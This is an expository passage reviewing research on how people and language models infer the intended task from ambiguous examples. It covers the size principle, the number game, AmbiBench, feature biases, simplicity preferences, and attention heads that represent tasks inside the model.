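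For the tennis reader, the category is the set of articles they would like. Suppose professional news (A) covers 200 articles and all tennis writing (C) covers 1,000. If the reader drew three articles at random from everything they like, the three match reports favour A over C by

$$\frac{(1/200)^3}{(1/1000)^3} = 5^3 = 125 \text{ to } 1.$$

Someone who likes all tennis writing would be unlikely to happen to pick three pieces of professional news. But if the feed had offered only match reports and the reader had liked all three, a reader with task C would have liked them too, so the reports would not help distinguish the two tasks.

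How much this matters depends on the probabilities the recommender started with. In the previous section's fictional group of 100 readers, 60 wanted A, 10 wanted C and 10 wanted D. Once the match reports have ruled out B, A has 60 of the remaining 80 readers, or 75%. If the reader drew the articles from what they like, A's probability rises to 99.7%. The articles and the reader's verdicts are identical in both cases, so a recommender given only a list of liked articles cannot tell which case it is in.

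The principle helps little when two tasks are almost the same size, as C and D are. Three match reports favour D by less than 1%. The principle also favours tasks that are too narrow. If there are 50 match reports, a task that sends only match reports beats A by 64 to 1, and one that sends only the three articles the reader picked beats A by almost 300,000 to 1. A learner has to start with a low probability for such tasks, or it will never recommend anything new.

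People do seem to give more weight to small categories. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) used similarity ratings for pairs of things, such as two birds or two tools. They treated each feature, such as having wings, as a possible category and estimated its weight, meaning how much a pair's similarity rating rose when both things had the feature. The size principle predicts that a feature's weight is inversely proportional to the number of things that have it. The average correlation between size and weight was −0.43 across 15 categories from one database, −0.63 across 17 other sets of words, and −0.42 across five sets of photographs.

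The effect was in the right direction in almost every case, but its strength varied widely, even between nearly identical sets of fruit, and the researchers could not explain why. Similarity ratings are also only indirect evidence about sampling. Peterson and Griffiths describe an earlier argument that the same pattern can arise without random sampling if people prefer features whose members are all alike.

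### Whether language models reason this way

Most tests of language models use the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999. A computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule. The player sees a few and judges whether the program would also produce some other number. The numbers 2, 16 and 4 fit both "even numbers" and "powers of two". There are 50 even numbers in the range and 7 powers of two, so the size principle favours powers of two by about 7 to 1 after the first number and 364 to 1 after all three.

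In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, this game and a version with cities, where Frankfurt and Marseille might be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere. For each set of one to four examples, they checked how closely a model's yes-or-no answers matched the smallest category that fitted. People's answers moved towards that category as the examples accumulated, but the models' answers mostly did not, and in most cases they matched it no better than random answers. Llama-3-8B said yes to 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people. GPT-4o improved slightly at three and four examples.

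GPT-4o almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked directly about a number's properties, so lack of knowledge does not explain its result. When the prompt listed the properties of every number in the question, GPT-4o's answers followed the human pattern closely. Two worked examples that showed reasoning about a shared property had a similar effect on GPT-4o. The smaller models improved less consistently. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that models can favour the smaller category if something makes the candidates prominent.

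The improvement could also occur if a model simply required each new number to have every property that the examples share. This rule often picks out the smallest category without any reasoning about how the program chose the examples. A better test would keep the examples the same but change the account of where they came from, as with the reader whose feed offered only match reports. A model that follows the size principle because it reasons about how the examples were chosen should then stop preferring the smaller category. None of the number-game experiments described here ran this test.

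A model can also favour small categories too much. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's o1-mini about every number from 1 to 100 for each of 255 example sets. Given a single number, people extended the category to nearby numbers and to numbers that shared a rule, such as multiples of five. The model mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Its answers became more like people's as the number of examples grew.

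The researchers compared the answers with those of several mathematical learners, using a distance that is 0 for identical predictions and at most 1. The learner closest to o1-mini (0.42) chose the category that made the examples most probable, with no prior beliefs about which categories are plausible. Given one example, it chose the category containing only that number. Removing the size principle from the standard learner increased its distance to o1-mini from 0.56 to 0.65, but slightly reduced its distance to people, from 0.36 to 0.33. On this evidence, o1-mini resembled a learner that applies the size principle without the prior that should limit its effect, while the principle did little to explain the human answers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B generalized less systematically than o1-mini.

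Newer models can err in the opposite direction. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychology experiments for comparing models with people, includes a trial with the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of 11 participants thought 41 was likely to come next, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered yes in all ten runs, on the grounds that all the numbers were odd. There are 50 odd numbers in the range but only 25 numbers from 15 to 39, so the size principle favours that interval, which excludes 41, by 8 to 1. Someone who considers "odd numbers" a much more natural rule could still reasonably answer yes. The researchers picked this trial because the models and people disagreed on it, so it doesn't show how often they disagree.

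A language model can also suggest the candidate tasks while a separate calculation weighs them. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, Ellis (2023) had the model Codex propose up to 100 rules in English for each set of numbers. A second step translated each rule into a short program and counted the numbers it covered. Ordinary probability calculations then combined the size principle with a prior fitted to human judgments. The result closely predicted the average ratings of eight people, whereas GPT-4's direct answers were quite different from theirs. Proposing rules at random, without using the examples, worked poorly because there are too many possible rules. Codex therefore seems to have been useful for generating the candidate tasks, which the formula cannot do.

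### AmbiBench

Numbers have many overlapping properties, which makes it hard to say exactly how ambiguous a set of them is. AmbiBench, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2022, is much simpler. Every sentence in it has two features, and either one could determine whether the correct label is X or Y. The six features come in three pairs:

| One possible task | The other possible task | Example sentence |
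|---|---|---|
| Is the subject a human or an animal? | Is the location indoors or outdoors? | The duck is in the canyon. |
| Is the leader religious or secular? | Is the pronoun "he" or "she"? | She is in the museum with the rabbi. |
| Is the subject a proper noun? | Does the sentence contain a negation? | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

The researchers generated the sentences from templates so they could control which features appeared together. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models in several sizes, versions of those models that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, and two models from other developers. Paid participants saw the same prompts.

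#### Instructions

The first experiment measured how much an instruction helps when the examples don't show which feature determines the label. Each prompt had two labelled sentences, such as "The hawk is in the canyon" with the label X and "The director is in the museum" with the label Y. The label could depend on the subject or on the location. The model or participant then had to label a third sentence, "The hiker is in the meadow", which would get a different label depending on which feature was used. An informative instruction named the feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". The redacted version had "[category withheld]" in place of the feature's name. Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction.

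With redacted instructions, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected when nothing in the prompt favours either feature. Some of the models without human-feedback training did worse because they answered with other letters, such as Z. People did better only on negation, which they identified every time. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable. The negation result probably rests on fewer than ten people, because the 84 participants each saw one prompt and were spread over six tasks and two kinds of instruction.

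With informative instructions, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. The two largest models with human-feedback training, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which lacked this training, and the smaller models that had it.

#### Up to twenty examples

The second experiment always used the redacted instruction, so only the examples could identify the task. The example sentences came one at a time, and the participant or model received the correct label after each prediction. Each model again got 720 prompts of twenty examples, and each of the 96 participants did one set of twenty.

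The two features varied independently here, so they agreed half the time and the ambiguity should have disappeared quickly. The first example shows only which letter goes with which value. Each later example halves the chance that both features still fit, to 6% after five examples and 0.2% after ten. Mistakes near the end of a set therefore come from poor inference rather than ambiguity.

Such mistakes were common. The best model, text-davinci-002, significantly outperformed the participants, but every model did considerably worse than a Bayesian oracle, a calculation that assumes guessing until the examples settle the task and perfect accuracy afterward. The oracle's score is slightly lower than a perfect learner's would be. After one example, the two features still imply the same label for half of all possible next sentences, so a perfect learner would already be right 75% of the time.

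The ordinary GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters reliably beat the one with 175 billion and did about as well as people. Human-feedback training made the smaller model worse and the larger one much better. The researchers warn against calling these results superhuman, because twenty nearly identical sentences are tedious and the human participants may have lost concentration.

A model could label the examples well without being able to describe the task. After the twenty examples, the researchers asked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to name the withheld category. The models sometimes named it correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns but struggled with the other four features. Asking these models which task they had inferred would therefore have been an unreliable check.

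#### Training on ambiguous examples

The third experiment tested whether a model can learn to handle ambiguity in general. Tamkin and colleagues took the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had done badly, and trained it further on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks. They then tested it on the remaining pair, whose features it had not been trained on. They did this for each of the three pairs.

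Each training prompt contained 4 to 20 examples, and both features varied. In a control version, only one feature varied within each prompt; for instance, the sentences might mention both humans and animals but only indoor locations. The control model was trained on the same kinds of sentences and labels, but its prompts never required it to identify which of two features determined the label.

Training on the ambiguous prompts closed the gap to text-davinci-002 on all three pairs, and the trained model seemed to do better over the first eight examples. The control training brought no improvement, which is good evidence that the gains came from practice at choosing between features and not just from familiarity with the format. The new tasks still had two features and two letters, like the old ones, so the experiment does not show that the skill would transfer to messier requests. Tamkin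 and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's human-feedback data contained ambiguous instructions with examples, which would explain the success of its larger models, but they could not check because OpenAI did not release the data.

#### What may have changed since 2022

AmbiBench's rankings of particular models are now mostly of historical interest, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones. Two later experiments are similar enough to be informative. In the message-sorting task of Nguyen and colleagues, current models came close to the optimum when they could reason first, but the prompts, unlike AmbiBench's, listed all the possible rules.

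*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the other experiment, in which a model had to choose a number from a pair. In the clear version, the examples showed that [2, 5] gives 2 and [3, 4] gives 4, so the rule is to choose the even number. In the ambiguous version, the second example was [4, 3], which also gives 4, so the rule could be to choose either the even number or the first one. The model chose the even number 94% of the time after the clear examples and never after the ambiguous ones. It was apparently Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the paper's main model, which is far smaller than the 175-billion-parameter models that AmbiBench seemed to require. The 0% score does not show that the model misread the ambiguous examples, because always choosing the first number would fit them equally well and also score zero.

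Yang and colleagues also found a case in which a model answered incorrectly even though one of the examples, strictly speaking, settled the task. The prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, and then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the model answered "America". The missile fits both "who made it" and "which country is it from", but Siri fits only the first, since Apple is not a country.

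To find an explanation, the researchers identified attention heads in the model (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output, converted into words, describes the task, such as "city" when the task is to name a capital. Prompts with the missile activated the heads for the intended task less strongly than clear prompts did, and the heads for the country task more strongly. In 14 of 17 tasks, the number of such heads or the strength of their output rose with accuracy as the researchers added examples. If this explanation is right, a misleading example can make the model give more weight to a task that another example has already ruled out, whereas a strict learner would give that task none.

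### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

Advice on prompting often concentrates on the number of demonstrations, which is easy to control. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) compared this number directly with what the demonstrations reveal. It gives the example prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Tokyo and Paris are each their country's capital and largest city, so the answer could be Washington or New York. The demonstrations Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul would rule out capitals. Two identifying examples like these clarify the task more than any number of countries like Japan and France.

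Tong and colleagues state this as a bound. With $N$ demonstrations, the difference between the model's probability for an answer and the correct probability is eventually at most

$$\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon.$$

The rate $\alpha$ reflects how much evidence an average demonstration gives against the rival task that is hardest to exclude. The term $\varepsilon$ covers the model's departures from ideal inference, and $\beta$ covers everything else that does not depend on $N$. If every demonstration fits this rival as well as the intended task, a longer prompt does not help.

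They tested this on two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. One task was to name the sport associated with a country, and the other was to name the person associated with a company, such as its founder. For each task, they prepared ten ambiguous demonstrations, which several rules could explain, and ten identifying ones, which pointed more clearly to a single rule. The test questions were the same for both sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five repetitions.

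| Task and model | Demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 30B | ambiguous | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| Sports, 30B | identifying | 18 | 41 | 56 |
| Sports, 235B | ambiguous | 27 | 27 | 20 |
| Sports, 235B | identifying | 42 | 54 | 60 |
| People, 30B | ambiguous | 74 | 78 | 82 |
| People, 30B | identifying | 91 | 95 | 99 |
| People, 235B | ambiguous | 71 | 71 | 65 |
| People, 235B | identifying | 94 | 93 | 85 |

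Demonstrations that identified the task did better than ambiguous ones in every comparison. For the larger model, two identifying demonstrations beat eight ambiguous ones on both tasks. On the sports task, the gap widened as the number of demonstrations increased, as the theory predicts. On the people task, the gap stayed at roughly 20 points, and the larger model got worse with eight demonstrations of either kind, which the theory does not explain. The two pools also contained different countries, companies and answers, so they may have differed in more than their ambiguity. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), by the same authors, relies on the same experiment, so it does not add independent support.

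A second experiment removed that problem by using arithmetic. The hidden task was to add two numbers, and the alternatives were to subtract or multiply them, all modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17). The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three rules, so it doesn't help identify the task. The identifying pairs gave a different result under each rule. The researchers replaced 5% of the answers with wrong ones so that no example was conclusive. A single correct answer to an identifying pair still favours addition over either alternative by 304 to 1.

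When a quarter of the demonstrations were identifying, this became almost exactly the calculation from the start of the section, with $r = 0.75$. If no identifying pair has appeared, the three tasks are equally likely, so two-thirds of the probability is on the wrong ones. After $N$ demonstrations, the probability an ideal learner leaves on the wrong tasks should therefore be about $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.75^N$, which is 50% after one demonstration, 21% after four and 7% after eight. In the researchers' simulations, the ideal learner left 50%, 22% and 8%. Most of the remaining error came from prompts that contained no identifying pair.

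Small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) learned the same game much less efficiently. After eight demonstrations, of which a quarter were identifying on average, five trained networks still had an average error of 45%. Their error fell to 5% only after 64 demonstrations. When every demonstration was identifying, the networks reached 6% error after eight.

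## Which task a model infers when a prompt fits several

Many prompts contain no examples that show which task is intended, but the model still has to answer. If the tennis reader has marked three match reports and the next article is a satire about Wimbledon, the recommender must either send it or skip it, and each choice fits some of the remaining tasks but not others. When two features explain the examples equally well, a model often follows one far more than the other, which researchers call a feature bias.

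### Measuring feature bias

To measure it, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, wrote prompts with 16 demonstrations on which two features always agreed. In one case, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. The model then labelled 1,200 new inputs on which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. The score for a feature $h$ is the share of these test inputs on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches it:

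$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)].$$

There are only two labels and the features always disagree on the test inputs, so the two scores add up to 100%. A score near 50% is hard to interpret because the model may follow each feature half the time, or it may have found neither and be guessing.

The researchers shuffled the demonstrations, corrected for any general preference for one label, and averaged the results over three random sets. They tested two GPT-3 models from OpenAI, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model followed the feature the dataset's creators intended. "Entailment" means that one sentence follows from another, and "word overlap" means that all the words of one text also appear in the other.

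| Original feature and its rival | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or topic | 56 | 92 |
| Sentiment or length | 98 | 99 |
| Sentiment or final punctuation mark | 98 | 99 |
| Entailment or genre | 12 | 66 |
| Entailment or word overlap | 31 | 61 |
| Answer to a question or the question's first word | 40 | 80 |
| Answer to a question or word overlap | 41 | 71 |
| Toxicity or gender mentioned | 48 | 46 |
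| Toxicity or words in capitals | 32 | 49 |

Both models followed sentiment almost every time when the rival was length or punctuation. Only the instruction-tuned model clearly preferred it to topic.

The models differed most on pairs of texts. The base model usually followed the rival feature, while the instruction-tuned model followed the original one in every such comparison. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the tuned model to similar tasks. If so, it was better at guessing what the creators of standard datasets want, but not necessarily what a particular user wants. A user who wanted to sort sentence pairs by genre would have been better off with the base model.

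### Steering a model towards the other feature

Si and colleagues separately tested four ways a user can indicate the intended task when it conflicts with a model's bias. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", put an instruction before the examples, added an explanation to each example ("The review is from Yelp reviews. Therefore, the answer is 0"), or replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with identifying ones. The first row of the table shows how often the models followed the intended feature without any of these changes, and the other rows show the change in percentage points. The averages for the original feature leave out the sentiment tasks, where there was little room for improvement.

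| Intervention | Base, original feature | Tuned, original feature | Base, rival feature | Tuned, rival feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Identifying examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions barely helped the base model and sometimes made it less likely to do the intended task. When told to sort reviews by topic, it did so 22% of the time, compared with 44% without the instruction. Every method had some effect on the tuned model, but even explanations, the most effective, got it to use the rival feature only 64% of the time on average.

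The result for identifying examples is the most surprising. Eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the unwanted feature outright, and for an ideal learner one would have been enough. The tuned model nevertheless followed the intended rival feature only about 52% of the time. The averages also hide very large differences between features. This table shows how often the tuned model followed various rivals of sentiment when the researchers wanted it to:

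| Intended feature | No help | Identifying examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8% | 99% | >99% | 99% | 74% |
| Length | 1% | 24% | 72% | 19% | 57% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 44% | 13% | 38% | 44% |
| Final punctuation mark | 1% | 2% | 3% | 15% | 50% |

Si and colleagues conclude that strong biases are hard to overcome. That was true of punctuation, but three of the four methods almost completely removed the model's initial bias against topic, which was also strong. The kind of feature seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the initial bias. The researchers note that it was hardest to steer the model towards features unrelated to meaning, such as length and word overlap.

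Some of these failures may have a cause other than bias. A model that cannot reliably tell whether every word of one sentence appears in another will not use word overlap, however clearly the prompt asks for it. The researchers give this as a likely reason for the poor results on overlap. It is a less convincing explanation for punctuation, since a final exclamation mark should be easier to recognise. The label words for punctuation, "period" and "other" after the question "End punctuation?", were also not very helpful.

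#### Newer models

Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, so the exact percentages are probably of little use for judging current models. Newer experiments test for biases less directly but still find them. Bazigaran and Sohn estimated how strongly people and o1-mini favoured mathematical rules over ranges of neighbouring numbers when either could explain the examples. On a scale where 1 means only rules count, the best fit was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini. The newer models that settled on "odd numbers" in the CogGym trial may have the same bias.

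Current models also seem much better than text-davinci-002 at letting examples overrule a description, at least if they can reason first. In the message-sorting task of Nguyen and colleagues, some prompts contained a note about the rule and stated that the note had a 50% chance of being relevant. An ideal learner raises or lowers that probability depending on how well the note matches the sorted messages. A cruder learner keeps it at 50% until the messages rule the note out completely. The researchers compared the models with both learners on new messages for which the two learners made noticeably different predictions. After four sorted messages, Claude Haiku 5.5 was closer to the ideal learner 99% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 87% of the time. Without reasoning, GPT-6 Sol was closer only 45% of the time, no better than chance.

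The prompts in these experiments listed every possible rule, which left little room for a model's own bias, but a user who supplies a few labelled reviews provides no such list. None of the experiments tested whether reasoning also helps a current model detect that the labels depend on punctuation.

### Preference for the simpler task

In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether models pick the simplest task that fits. They trained small transformers from scratch on two kinds of random sequence. Each symbol depends only on the one before it in the simple kind, and on the three before it in the complex kind. The simple kind is a special case of the complex kind in which the two earlier symbols make no difference. A simple sequence therefore fits both, but the two explanations lead to different predictions if the sequence is short.

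The trained networks' predictions matched the correct statistics in both cases. They followed the statistics of pairs of symbols after a simple sequence and of groups of four after a complex one.

The explanation does not require any built-in liking for simplicity. Suppose a sequence $X$ of length $T$ uses $V$ different symbols, and let $s$ be the number of earlier symbols on which each one depends. For long sequences, the probability of $X$ under all rules of that kind is approximately

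$$\log p(X \mid s) \approx \text{fit}_s(X) - \frac{V^s(V-1)}{2} \log T.$$

The first term measures how well the best rule of that kind fits the sequence. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of probabilities the rule has to specify, $V^s(V-1)$. With three symbols, that is 6 probabilities for the simple kind and 54 for the complex kind. If a simple rule produced the sequence, both kinds fit about equally well and the penalty favors the simple kind. If a complex rule produced it, the complex kind fits better by an amount that grows in proportion to $T$, which eventually outweighs a penalty that grows only with $\log T$. A flexible kind of rule spreads its probability over many sequences, much as a large category does under the size principle.

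An experiment with linear regression gave the same result in a case where both explanations fit perfectly. Each task had ten hidden coefficients, and in the simpler tasks the last five were always zero. When a simpler task had generated five to nine examples, coefficients of either kind could reproduce them exactly, but the network's predictions were closer to the solution whose last five coefficients were zero.

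This preference depended on training. When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on complex sequences, the networks used complex statistics even for simple ones. Another network was trained on sequences in which each symbol depended on either one or three earlier symbols. When the true number was four, it behaved as if the number were three, and when it was two, its behaviour did not clearly match either one or three. So the networks seem to have inferred the simplest kind of task they were trained on, rather than the simplest task in any absolute sense.

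#### A test on GPT-4

The same paper includes a small test on a full-sized language model, GPT-4. The prompts contained strings of five to seven binary digits, each with a label. The label could be the first digit or the majority value of three other digits. When the examples fit both rules, GPT-4's answers to new strings followed the first digit. When they fit only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with the majority.

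The second result is weaker than it looks. In that condition, the researchers used only examples on which the two rules disagreed, so the label was always the opposite of the first digit. "Reverse the first digit" therefore fits every example and also gives the right answer for every test string. GPT-4 may not have inferred the majority rule at all. That would still be a preference for simplicity, but it would not show that the model can infer a complex task when the examples require it.

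The first result also has an alternative explanation, because the simple rule concerned the first digit, which is prominent because of its position. Testing a rule such as "copy the fourth digit" would have separated the effect of simplicity from that of position.

#### When simplicity helps

A model's tendency to infer simple tasks is useful if users mostly want simple tasks, and it saves them from ruling out every elaborate alternative. It does harm when a spurious feature is simpler than the intended one. For example, word overlap is easier to check than entailment, and the base GPT-3 model followed word overlap more than twice as often as entailment.

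Researchers have studied this problem mainly in the training of neural networks. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Which feature a network relies on then depends on how much data it has, because a complicated rule shortens the total description only if it explains enough of the data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) adapted the network's activation functions to each dataset. The altered networks generalized better on four kinds of problem, including ones with misleading shortcuts, by learning more complex solutions. Neither result is about prompts, but the reason to favour a short rule is at least as strong for a prompt with 16 examples as for a training set with thousands.

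Simplicity does not explain the sentiment results, however. Both GPT-3 models almost always followed sentiment, even though "does the review end with an exclamation mark?" is a far simpler rule than "is the review positive?" by any ordinary measure, such as the length of a program that checks it. The results of Deora and colleagues suggest that models may favour the kinds of task that were more common in training, and people write about whether a review is favourable far more than about how it ends. This explanation is a guess, because Si and colleagues did not establish where the biases came from.

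#### Finding the simplest explanation

Choosing the simpler of two tasks is also easier than finding the simplest one among many. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) had models write the explanations themselves. Each problem described an invented hierarchy of categories with some facts missing, and the model had to supply general statements that would explain a list of observations. A version with familiar categories might include observations about rats and squirrels. "All rodents are mammals" explains them in one statement, while "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" are equally valid but take two.

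The researchers scored whether an answer explained all the observations and, separately, whether it matched the simplest explanation. With one missing fact and a single-level hierarchy, every model scored above 80% on both. With several missing facts and more levels, the scores fell and moved further apart. On the largest hierarchies, all the models in the main comparison explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but almost never gave the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, two stronger reasoning models from OpenAI, did better overall but also gave valid explanations noticeably more often than the simplest ones. A common mistake was to repeat an observation as its own explanation, which resembles o1-mini's behaviour in the number game after a single example.

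*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the possibility that people do not have a strong bias for shorter rules either, contrary to an influential mathematical model of human learning. A language model that always chose the shortest rule might therefore be bad at inferring what a user meant.

### How models represent a task internally

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a model's task from its answers. Yang and colleagues looked inside the model while it worked, examining the attention heads mentioned in the previous section, whose outputs decode into words that describe the task.

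Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads. The researchers converted each head's output into the words it most resembled. They counted a head as representing a task if, for at least a tenth of the prompts in a given style, at least one of its top ten words was on a list of words describing that task. For example, one head produced "cities" after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which contains no such word. It also produced "cities" after "The capital city of Japan is", but that result alone would prove little because the word "city" is in the prompt. When the task was to name the company that makes a product, the same head produced "companies".

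Across 17 tasks, among prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used an instruction or examples. This overlap suggests that the model converts both kinds of task specification, at least partly, into a common form, which would explain how one can make up for what the other leaves out.

To test whether the heads affect the answer, the researchers recorded their average outputs on normal prompts and inserted them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". The model then often named the capital, although the prompt did not mention capitals. Outputs recorded from prompts about currencies did not have this effect. The inserted outputs restored between 10% and 90% of normal performance, depending on the task, so these heads contribute much more to some tasks than to others.

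Heads other than the task heads retrieve facts about the subject, which for Japan might include Tokyo, the Japanese language and kimonos. When the researchers strengthened the output of the task heads, more of the retrieval heads produced the correct fact, and the model correctly answered some of the prompts it had originally got wrong. A weak task signal can therefore cause an error even if the model has stored the answer.

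#### First number or even number

This mechanism may explain the number-pair result from the previous section. The model's score for choosing the even number fell from 94% to 0% when the examples also fit choosing the first number, even though the test pairs were the same.

The result shows an extreme feature bias. If the model always picked one of the two numbers, it must have chosen by position every time and never by evenness. Like GPT-4 with the binary digits, it favoured the rule about what comes first. Even the clear examples do not strictly settle the task, because their answers, 2 and 4, are also powers of two. For the pair [1, 6], a rule that selects powers of two would give 1 instead of 6. The model's 94% score shows that it rarely applied such a rule, and most people probably wouldn't either.

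The ambiguous examples activated fewer of the heads associated with even numbers and more of those associated with the first number. Yang and colleagues say that the competing task dilutes the signal of the intended one. The retrieval step then receives a stronger signal for the wrong task. The missile example shows the same pattern.

The evidence for competition is weaker than the evidence for the heads themselves. The heads' activity changes along with the answer, but the researchers did not report restoring the right answer to an ambiguous prompt by suppressing the rival heads, and they call this part of their work exploratory. In the number-pair case, the heads for the "even" task decoded into words such as "pair", "two" and "couple", but not "even". Every list in the experiment was a pair of numbers, so these heads may have represented the input rather than the task. The heads for the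 other task are more convincing because they decoded into "first", "starting" and "beginning".

### How demonstrations combine

A model has to form one task signal from several demonstrations, some of which may be more informative than others. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* studied this process using function vectors. A function vector is the combined output of a particular set of attention heads at the end of the prompt. Adding it to the model's internal state on a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. These heads are mostly different from the ones whose outputs decode into task words, so the two studies describe different parts of the process.

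The researchers extracted a separate vector for each demonstration by preventing the heads from attending to the others. A weighted sum of these vectors came very close to the vector for the whole prompt. In the main model, Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Each demonstration thus appears to contribute separately to the task.

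The weights are what matter for ambiguity. In ordinary prompts, they depended mostly on position, with later examples counting for more. The researchers then built prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every identifying one. In one task, putting verbs into the past tense, 3 of the 10 examples were identifying. A verb such as "cut" was ambiguous because it also fits the task of copying the word, as "menu" did in the translation prompts. When the examples could not influence one another, the identifying ones received 32% of the attention that went to examples, close to the 30% expected from their number. In the intact model, where later examples can draw on earlier ones, the identifying examples received 61%.

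So the model apparently compared the examples and gave more weight to those that helped identify the task. Further tests supported this. When the researchers replaced the examples with ones from an unrelated task while computing the model's attention, it shifted back towards the ambiguous examples. Replacing the final question instead mainly changed how much attention the examples received overall, except in a group of tasks about capital letters, where the question itself was decisive.

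This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that an ambiguous example could mislead a model even next to a clear one. But the other 39% still goes to examples that fit the wrong task. An ideal learner adds up the log probabilities of the examples under each task, so one conclusive example rules out the rival task, however many other examples fit it. An attention head, by contrast, has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so any example can reduce the influence of another. This may be why models handle conclusive examples imperfectly, although neither study tested the idea.

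#### When one demonstration is wrong

The competition between tasks is easier to observe when one demonstration clearly supports a different task. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small Qwen3 and Llama models arithmetic problems in which an unknown symbol stood for an operation such as addition. They then changed the answer in one demonstration to fit another operation, such as multiplication. No single operation then fits every demonstration, so this is strictly a conflict rather than an ambiguity. A learner that allows for occasional errors in the demonstrations should choose the operation that fits most of them.

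The models often did not follow the majority of the demonstrations. Across this task and another with invented words, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points, and by 58 in the worst case. The problem persisted even with seven correct demonstrations and only one wrong one. When the wrong demonstration turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the wrong operation 81% of the time. The size of the drop also depended on where the wrong demonstration appeared in the prompt, even though every demonstration carried the same amount of evidence.

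Jiao, Wang and Hu traced both operations through the sequence of layers that a transformer uses to process text. The early and middle layers contained information about both the correct and the wrong operation, and only the late layers showed a clear preference. In one analysis, the researchers asked for the name of the operation and measured the probabilities near the final layer. With correct demonstrations, the correct name had a probability of 53% and the wrong one 0%. With one wrong demonstration, the probabilities were 39% and 22%.

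They also identified two groups of heads that contributed to the errors. Heads in the early and middle layers attended too strongly to particular positions in the prompt, and heads in the late layers gave too much support to the wrong operation. Disabling a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10%, which is better evidence that they cause errors than a change in their activity alone would be. A model can therefore represent the intended task internally and still perform a different one.

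### From small tasks to open-ended requests

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with one-word answers, and the researchers knew both candidate tasks in advance. Open-ended requests differ in ways that could greatly affect which task a model infers.

Some evidence suggests that the internal mechanisms also affect answers longer than one word. Yang and colleagues found attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose outputs decoded into "Python" or "JavaScript", and tested them on 164 programming problems. When they moderately strengthened the Python heads during a JavaScript problem, the model switched to Python 90% of the time. When they strengthened the heads too much, the model repeated the word "Python". In the printed example of a successful switch, the Python code sits inside JavaScript comments, so the switch was not always complete.

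However, every task in that study has a name, such as the name of a programming language. The method finds only representations that decode into words on a list, and the researchers acknowledge that it could miss more abstract ones. For example, a recommender could be asked for "match reports, but not too many, and nothing about doping", a task that no single word describes. The study of function vectors was similarly limited to simple mappings from one word to another.

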